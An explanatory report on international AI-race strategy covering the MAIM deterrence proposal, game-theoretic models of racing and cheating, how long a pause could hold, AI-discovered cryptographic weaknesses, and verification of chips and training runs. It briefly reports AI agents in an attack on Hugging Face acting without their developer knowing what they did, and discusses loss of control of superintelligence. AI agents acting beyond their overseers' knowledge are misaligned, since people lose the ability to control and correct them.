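In March 2025 three Americans published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that proposes relying on rivals' fear instead of trying to calm it. They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction.

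A country that builds superintelligence before anyone else can dominate its rivals if it stays in control, and endangers them as well as itself if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project while they still can, whether by covert interference, cyberattack or, at the extreme, physical attack. A government that foresees this should decide not to try to build superintelligence first.

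MAIM's threat of sabotage is close to the last-resort enforcement in MIRI's draft treaty, but without the treaty. It is also incompatible with winning the race, because under MAIM China would sabotage an American bid for a decisive lead. Neither side should protect its data centres so heavily that the other could no longer threaten them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could instead hide and harden its projects and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but note that it leaves a decisive American victory possible.

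For MAIM to work, each rival must be able to see what the others are building and know roughly which step would provoke an attack. Rivals must also believe the threat and be able to carry it out without starting a wider war. Critics have challenged each of these conditions, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to several of their objections.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are visible to well-resourced states because most laboratories have lax security. Wildeford and Delaney had warned that developers might learn to spread training over many sites, and that outsiders would find it hard to judge even a visible project. July's attack on Hugging Face supports their warning, because OpenAI did not know what its own agents were doing.

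Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat but would get them only if the threat already worked. Espionage could start the process, but MAIM would then depend on laboratories that foreign spies can enter, where models are also easier to steal.

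**Known red lines.** The best-defined red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. But a developer can approach it gradually. AI has come to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and there was no obvious point along the way at which China should have attacked. It is also unclear how much time would remain after the line was crossed. MIRI says a recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years.

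They also argue that a red line need not be exact. The United States has never specified how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. Rivals could clarify what they would tolerate over time. This is a reasonable argument about sudden attacks, which everyone can recognise, but it is less convincing about a share of research that rises gradually. A more exact definition also has a drawback. An interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

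Analysts disagree about whether a threat to attack a rival's AI projects is credible. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects vulnerable, partly because the data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, out of reach of conventional attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. An attacker would also risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear force, so China might prefer to risk American dominance rather than attack.

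Sabotage may not achieve much either. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Abecassis had not yet seen sabotage halt the race in tabletop exercises where players act out an AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that deterrence would slow AI rather than stop it permanently.

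Suppose a state would gain *V* from dominance and lose *L* if rivals disabled its project, and the rivals' chance of success is *s*. On average, the state gains by trying unless *s* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *L*), a condition of the same form as the one for Wagman's pact. If dominance is worth 20 times as much as the lost project, rivals need a better than 95% chance of stopping the project. An even chance would be enough if they made the loss as large as the gain, but that would mean punishing the country far beyond its AI projects. MIRI is concerned that MAIM would have to move in this direction, from blocking a project to threatening general war.

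Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that has to protect itself against sabotage has less to spend on research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods may push it towards safer ones. These benefits are real but much smaller than the benefit of preventing the race.

**Limited escalation.** Nuclear deterrence is stable because each side could still retaliate after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the cost of nuclear war if it does not, and *I* the cost of the attempt. A first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

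(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, striking first is better than waiting only if the prize exceeds 102 when the strike has an even chance of working, or 10,000 when the chance is 1%. Reliable retaliation therefore makes waiting the better choice. In the model, the loser of an AGI race has no such protection. It cannot strike back at a winner that dominates every field, and it shares in the disaster if the winner loses control of its AI, so each side has a reason to move first.

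Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong comparison. MAIM relies on disabling a project beforehand rather than retaliating afterwards, and they liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That answers the logical objection, but the example is not reassuring, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran five months after Hendrycks and Khoja wrote, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

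### What happens if a state ignores the threat

If a state keeps racing regardless, Hendrycks and Khoja would have its rivals escalate step by step, to show that they are serious and give that state chances to back down. If it responded by hardening its project and refusing to negotiate, the others would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". At that point deterrence has failed, and the rivals must either accept the state's superintelligence or fight a major war. Against terrorists and other small groups, *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on keeping chips and dangerous models out of their hands, because threatening to destroy data centres would do little to deter groups that have none.

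MAIM also needs more cooperation than its name suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version requires no new treaty, but that more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They recommend talks about red lines and agreed steps of escalation, and see deterrence as a path to binding agreements. Abecassis would place the red lines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which rivals could monitor more easily. With verification, enforcement and these earlier red lines, MAIM would look much like the halt agreement that Abecassis also helped to draft.

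Mazarr, who works at the research organisation RAND, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, rather than threaten to do so. Each would also keep watch on the other, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand AI-driven attacks and accidents. He thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small steps that no rival could turn into sudden dominance.

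Early in 2026 Mazarr thought a series of dangerous AI incidents might begin within months, and July's attack on Hugging Face fits that expectation. Recent AI progress is harder to interpret. It has sped up considerably, but China is still close behind the United States, so no one yet has a lead that others can't close. If someone did, the promises in Mazarr's plan would be hardest to keep when they were most needed. His plan has no strong response to a state that secretly gains a decisive lead. MAIM does have one, but it might start a war.

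### When the enforcer is the greater danger

To enforce a worldwide limit on AI, a global body would have to know what happens inside every large data centre, and eventually inside many small ones. It would also need influence over who may do research, and enough power to overrule a nuclear-armed state. Critics fear that whoever captured such a body could use it to rule everyone, with no outside power left to resist.

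The economist Bryan Caplan made the underlying argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* in 2008. He observed that totalitarian governments have often softened because their leaders and citizens could see freer countries doing better. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. There would also be no other governments to correct its mistakes, so they might last indefinitely.

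More recent critics apply the argument to AI. The investor Peter Thiel told The New York Times in June 2025 that people's default answer to existential risks is one-world governance, and that a totalitarian world state should count as a catastrophe too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting powerful AI to a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Because they doubt that superintelligence is close or uncontrollable, they think drastic measures against it would do more harm than good. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

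These critics would rely mainly on resilience and many competing powers to deal with rule-breakers. Software companies would repair flaws before attackers used them, laboratories would screen orders for dangerous DNA, and no single AI system could bring down everything at once. This could work well against attacks that a society can survive and learn from, but it would not help much after an irreversible loss of control. If one actor could cause such a loss, many independent developers would only create more chances for it to happen.

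Resilience also depends on other countries. A pandemic that starts abroad will spread, and an unpatched system in one country can be used to attack another. Even a government that rejects global control of AI may therefore want shared ways to check for a particular danger. Trump told the UN in 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust".

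The objection is much weaker against an agency with the power only to inspect than against a world government. It applies at least as strongly to a national victory, because a country that won the race decisively would have no equal to check it and, unlike a global body, would not have to give other countries a vote.

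## What a rule-breaker gains when others comply

Voluntary promises might be enough if a country would gain little by racing ahead while others held back, but a country that would gain enormously may break even a strict treaty. The gain depends on how dangerous racing is, how soon others notice, how far the country gets before they respond, and what it can do with its lead.

### A game with two states

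Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The payoffs below are invented and only illustrate the incentives. Higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves.

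The payoffs change if racing also endangers both states. If either state races, there is now a probability *p* of a catastrophe that gives both −16 in place of their other payoffs. A state that races alone can then expect 4(1 − *p*) − 16*p*, or 4 − 20*p*. This is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint once *p* exceeds 5%, so a state that is sure its rival will hold back should hold back too. But if the rival races, the probability of catastrophe is *p* whether or not the other state joins in. Racing then yields 1 − 17*p* and restraint yields −16*p*, so racing is still better.

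The states now face an assurance problem, in which each would keep an agreement if it trusted the other to do the same. If *p* is 6%, a state should restrain itself only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 47% if *p* is 10%, and to 21% if *p* is 20%.

Whether governments hold back therefore depends heavily on how dangerous they believe racing is. Scher and colleagues quote estimates of the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, 10–25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 20% from Yoshua Bengio in 2023. Both are well above 5%, though they cover the total risk from AI, whereas *p* is only the danger that racing adds. A government that thinks the risks are a hoax would put *p* near zero and race whatever its rival did. The rival should then race too, even if it believes *p* is 20%, so one sceptical government is enough to prevent restraint.

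Researchers disagree about which game best describes the AI race between states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", or assurance problem, because the race endangers everyone in it. It also argues that no realistic commitment could change the relative payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake. If so, a treaty could do little about a prisoner's dilemma but might solve an assurance problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states that can race or pause, with a possible catastrophe that ruins both, to find out when self-interest would favour a moratorium.

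*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone always loses security, so both race. This conclusion follows almost directly from leaving catastrophe out of the security formula. The paper leaves it out on the grounds that a rival's superiority is an immediate threat while losing control of AI is a future one, which is a plausible account of how leaders think.

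The incentive to race also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger, which it does not in the example above. If each racer instead brings its own independent chance *p* of catastrophe, restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds about 5.9%, even when the other state is racing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in its own two-player game. When risks add up, a moderate risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a high enough risk makes racing a bad choice for each player whatever the other does. When risks do not add up, a high risk produces an assurance problem.

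As with Wagman's pact, detection can make restraint worthwhile even without any danger. Suppose *p* is zero again, and others catch a cheat with probability *q* and respond by racing. The cheat gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, or 4 − 3*q* on average. Cheating becomes worse than complying when *q* exceeds one third. This requires no sanctions, because losing the agreement is itself a penalty. Danger and detection also reinforce each other, so if *p* is 2%, a detection probability of just over one in five is enough.

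### An early model of the race

States can also cut corners on safety without breaking any agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

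The model also includes enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls with greater enmity and more teams. It rises with μ, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

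The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

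This result complicates the case for inspections, which would show each country how close its rival is. But the teams in the model cannot agree to stop, so they can use the information only to compete. Under an agreement, the same information could reassure each side that the other was holding back. If the agreement collapsed, that information would become dangerous, because each country would know exactly how little safety it could keep without falling behind.

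Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects. They had no data on real developers, so their model is better for judging whether each factor raises or lowers the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

### How long others have to respond

Neither the simple game nor the 2013 model includes time, but catching a cheat helps only if others can still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much time they would have. In the scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. They stop when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering but does not yet surpass human scientists in every field.

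Suppose the follower secretly resumes. Three lengths of time decide whether the leader can respond:

- The detection delay is the time from the start of the secret advance to its discovery.
- The implementation delay is the time from discovery until the leader's own development is running again.
- The catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level.

The leader keeps its lead only if the detection and implementation delays add up to less than the catch-up time, or if the pause is due to end before the follower catches up.

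At the start of the pause, the catch-up time is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. That is because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, a process called diffusion, and only the rest from its own research. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy. If the follower's own research advances at a constant speed *a*, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is *G*, the catch-up time is

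ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ.

But the follower's research speeds up during the pause, because both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and takes less time to reach the frozen frontier.

| Months into the pause when the follower starts cheating | Catch-up time |
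|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the follower would still look just as far behind.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower from cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if others catch it in time, a race follows, as in the simple game. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, close to the one in three above.

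If monitors make an average of *m* discoveries a month, the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To keep that chance at 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. At the start of the pause, that means about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months.

Monitoring also costs money, and in the example each country pays 27*m* for *m* discoveries a month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than about 0.056 discoveries a month. With that much monitoring, the window must be at least 6.89 months to prevent cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

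Changing the assumptions moves the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
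| The follower has as much compute as the leader but gets nothing from diffusion | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

The follower with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible. Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable to both countries.

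These dates depend on invented payoffs and costs, so negotiators should not take 18.9 months as a forecast. The model is more useful as a warning that a detection standard set on the first day will become too weak unless they tighten it as compute grows. Another remedy would be to limit new chips as well as research. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time shrinks only because research capacity grows, so a verified freeze on compute would stop it from shrinking, though the freeze would seriously hurt everyone who wanted the chips for other work.

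Deterring cheating in this model also takes much less monitoring than reliably preventing it. A 32% chance of timely detection makes a rational government indifferent between cheating and complying, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

A very dangerous race creates a different problem, because the threat to restart may not be believable. In the scenario behind the model, there is an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start, so a leader that discovered cheating would prefer to stay paused, and the follower could count on that. Gan calculates that the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and that the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. The halt treaty's supporters expect at least as much danger, which may explain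 why they would rather destroy a secret project than resume their own.

### How far ahead rivals are

An actual lead is hard to measure, but the available estimates are similar. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures Gan uses, estimates that the top developer's country leads by four to eight months, which is in line with the six months of delay that Scher and colleagues expect from a lone American pause. It puts the catch-up time at roughly 12 months. These estimates are judgements based on what is known about each side's models, and a company may be further ahead with models it has not released.

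Followers get some of their knowledge from the leader. The NSA (2026), the US agency for codebreaking and cybersecurity, and other agencies accused Chinese firms in September of copying American models. If the leader stops, followers soon have nothing new to copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3. On those numbers, better security at the leading laboratories would protect a lead more than slowing the rival's supply of chips would, though the model leaves out the cost of either.

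A lead of a given length is worth more as AI speeds up research. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three, so a three-month lead might be barely noticeable early on but amount to half of the progress near the end. However, this progress could take much longer. The median forecasts for it range from nine to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

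### Leading states, trailing states and small actors

The leading state is best able to turn a secret advance into dominance. It has the strongest models and the most compute, and its rivals cannot copy discoveries they do not know about. But it may need the advance less, because an agreement that freezes everyone's position keeps it ahead.

A cheating country's progress depends on how much compute it can hide. Gan assumes that the country secretly runs its normal research programme, but it would probably have to use much less compute if inspectors were watching its large data centres. The table, calculated with the same equations, shows how many months a leader would need to complete what is normally 18 months of progress, if its hidden compute grew as fast as the rest.

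| Share of the leader's normal research compute | Starting at the beginning of the pause | Starting two years into the pause |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 18 months | 6.5 months |
| 10% | 33 months | 15.5 months |
| 1% | 51 months | 30 months |

In this model, research capacity rises only with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold cut in compute slows progress by less than a hundredfold. A leader with 1% of its usual compute would still need two and a half years, which gives others far more time to notice.

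A trailing state is less able to break an agreement but usually has more reason to. In the simple game, it might value mutual restraint at 2 instead of 3 because the agreement keeps it in second place. It would then comply only if the danger of racing alone exceeded 10% or if others had a better than two in three chance of catching it. Gan finds the same effect. If the leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperation and the agreement can hold only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts less than three months.

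*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also supports the view that the trailing side is more likely to take risks. In its game, unsafe development earns more in every round, but the risk of losing everything builds up. Two players who are always safe earn 59 each in total. Two who are always unsafe would earn 68 each if nothing went wrong, so they do worse on average once the risk exceeds about 13%. The game leaves out most of what constrains a real government, such as allies and fear of retaliation.

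But a trailing state would struggle to keep a lead. In Gan's example, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the speed the leader would manage from the same level on the same date. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But even if the leader does nothing until the pause ends, it still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. The secret advance would therefore be decisive only if the follower could exploit its temporary lead before then.

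A small actor, such as a company or a minor state, has much less chance of overtaking the United States or China. By Gan's formula, an actor that was two years behind, had 1% of the leader's research compute and gained nothing from diffusion would need about three years to reach the frozen frontier. That is a little longer than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues would expect a pact between only the United States and China to last. A halt limited to those two countries would still give smaller actors extra time to catch up.

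Small actors may not need to catch up, though. For some of them, one dangerous capability would be enough.

### What the cryptography findings suggest

Cryptography provides the best recent evidence of what a single undisclosed capability might be worth. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. CyberScoop reported that its keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security. The other attack worked against a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

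On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed a more serious discovery (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods.

On 2 December, the NSA warned of discoveries affecting some systems in use. The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and valid, and that the centre had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

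A rule-breaker that made such a discovery would have told nobody and could have read messages that other governments believed were secure, perhaps including messages about how closely they were watching it. The discovery could also expose old secrets, because adversaries are already storing encrypted information to decrypt when they can, according to the NSA (2026).

The victims also could not fix the problem quickly once they learned of it. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to do this and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Some devices may need new hardware.

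In the simple game, if reading a rival's secrets raised the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 6, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from about 33% to 60%. Without detection, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed about 14%, instead of 5%, to deter cheating.

The value of these findings is still uncertain. The companies have not said which algorithms are affected or how much computing an attack would take, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that officials saw no immediate threat. Some discoveries have no practical use. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that Anthropic published an attack on 30 November on newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, but that the attack would need a quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations.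 Two companies independently found weaknesses in current cryptography, which suggests that others might soon find a weakness that a rule-breaker had kept secret.

### Reasons the gain may be smaller

A government that secretly takes the lead in AI research does not immediately gain economic or military power, because armies and industries take years to adopt new technology. It can also hardly introduce secret AI across its economy without revealing that it has broken the rules. These obstacles reduce the value of most secret advances, but they protect less against codebreaking and cyberattacks, which a small agency can carry out in secret with little help from the rest of the economy.

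Countries that comply can also use the AI they already have to defend themselves. In June, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months, but it also predicted that AI would improve defence over time. Some defences do not require the newest models. For example, about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses a newer encryption standard that is unaffected by the weaknesses disclosed in December.

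But an agreement could also make defence harder. Researchers found the weaknesses by testing new models, which a halt would have prevented them from building. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite in their statement, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a good reason to let authorised researchers look for weaknesses with existing models during a halt, but a weaker reason to allow unlimited development, because new models would also help attackers if somebody stole them.

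Finally, a violator faces the risk from its own AI, though this deters only a government that recognises the danger. A secret project might be more dangerous than an open one, because it cannot ask outside experts to check its work and has to hurry before others find it. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 20%, but the violating government believes it is 2%. In the simple game, that government expects 3.6 from racing alone, more than the 3 it would get by complying. At the true risk, its expected payoff is zero and its compliant rival's is −3.2.

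## Whether a violation can be detected in time

In Gan's example, a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat early enough to respond was enough to make cheating unattractive. Whether inspectors could achieve those odds depends on where the cheating happens. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden use, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden capacity, meaning existing chips outside the system.

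A cheat will violate an agreement where inspectors are least likely to detect it. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations in declared data centres but only 20% of those in hidden ones, a rational cheat would use a hidden one, making the whole system only about 20% effective (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

### Checking a declared training run

A developer's model and training methods are its most valuable secrets, and no government would let a rival's inspectors copy them. Inspectors would have to establish what the chips had done without seeing the model itself. Take the earlier example of a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP on 500,000 H100-equivalents. With the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, a check could go like this:

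1. The developer declares its chips and the run, and stores the code, the data and regular snapshots of the half-trained model. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, which does not reveal the contents but would stop matching if anyone altered the file.
2. Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips, and install seals and cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed.
3. Power meters record how hard the chips are working, and network taps copy the data that passes between them.
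4. Inspectors choose some stretches of the run at random. A separate computer, which both sides guard, loads the snapshot from the start of each stretch, repeats the training and checks that the result matches the next snapshot.
5. The same computer tests the finished model for whatever the agreement forbids. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the machine.
6. Inspectors compare the work they have verified with the most the chips could have done in that time. The data centre passes if too little is left over for a second, secret run.

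Inspectors can detect extensive falsification by repeating a small sample of a training run. If the developer had falsified 3% of the run's stretches and inspectors repeated 100 chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of repeating at least one false stretch. If the run had 10,000 stretches, this check would take 1% as much computing as the original run.

The final comparison is less precise. If the power readings left 5% of the chips' work unexplained, the unexplained work would be 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty but a tenth of the 10^27 FLOP limit in Forethought's. This kind of accounting therefore suits an agreement that limits only the largest runs.

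Devices attached to the chips could do much of the checking continuously. One such device, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a secure processor beside an AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or block the chip from connecting to others.

Each side would suspect the other of building in a secret way around the device. In *Part III* of their study of these devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One of their solutions is to use two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip whenever the processors' outputs differ.

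Inspectors would also closely examine a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 in the batch. They would almost certainly find one if there were 10,000, but would have only about a 10% chance if there were 100. Sampling therefore protects well against secret large-scale training, which needs thousands of chips, but poorly against theft, since a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a model.

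Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of development, but that physical access could often take their place.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Inspectors could start now | Permission to enter |
| Confidential computing, in which a chip runs only an agreed program and hides the data from its owner | Commercial versions; the AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic | Protection against a government that has the chips in its hands |
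| Repeating samples of the work | A method on paper | Computers that both sides trust; ways to recognise faked records |
| Power meters and network taps | Possibly suitable equipment | Reliable ways to tell from the readings what the chips did |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Designs and some related commercial technology | Perhaps two years of work on a version that fits existing chips |
| Limits on connections between chips | Technology that needs only minor changes | Access to install and watch them |

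Limits on chips' connections are among the most promising measures. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little data, but it would be of little use in a large training run, where chips constantly exchange large updates.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared chips than Scher and Thiergart are, mainly because inspectors who cannot tell what a cluster is doing can have it switched off. Confirming that a machine is off is much easier than confirming what it is computing. But Koopmanschap and Barten set aside commercial and legal obstacles, and a government would be reluctant to sign an agreement that might idle data centres worth billions of dollars whenever a measurement was unclear. An agreement would still be possible with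 poor verification technology, but it would be much more expensive.

### Following new chips from the factory

Only a few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think it unlikely that anyone could build a secret factory for such chips in the next few years.

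China has its own chip industry, and inspectors could count its chips only with Beijing's permission. But the industry is still small. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

American export controls have a much less encouraging record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. A developer with all of them in one place could have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks, but they are spread among many buyers.

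The true number smuggled into China could plausibly be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations cover almost 300,000, some of which may never have reached China. To estimate the unreported rest, Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is reported, with 25% as its middle guess, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate, based on the number of sellers on China's grey market and how much they sell, gave a similar total.

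Two cases make up most of the reported chips. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025. Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that smugglers were geting its best chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing them. He had known since 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, a company that Nvidia sold to until June 2025.

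Huang said that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into servers and sell those to data centres. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. A manufacturer that complies can still lose track of its chips after the first sale.

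An agreement could do better than export controls. A shared register could list every chip, and an inspector could confirm that each one had arrived. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China today, but if China had joined the agreement, its police would be expected to help find them. The smuggling figures reflect one country's attempt to keep chips out of another that wants them, which is harder than tracking chips with both countries' help.

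The register would still have to be extremely accurate. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If 1% of a shipment that size went missing, it could fill two hidden data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

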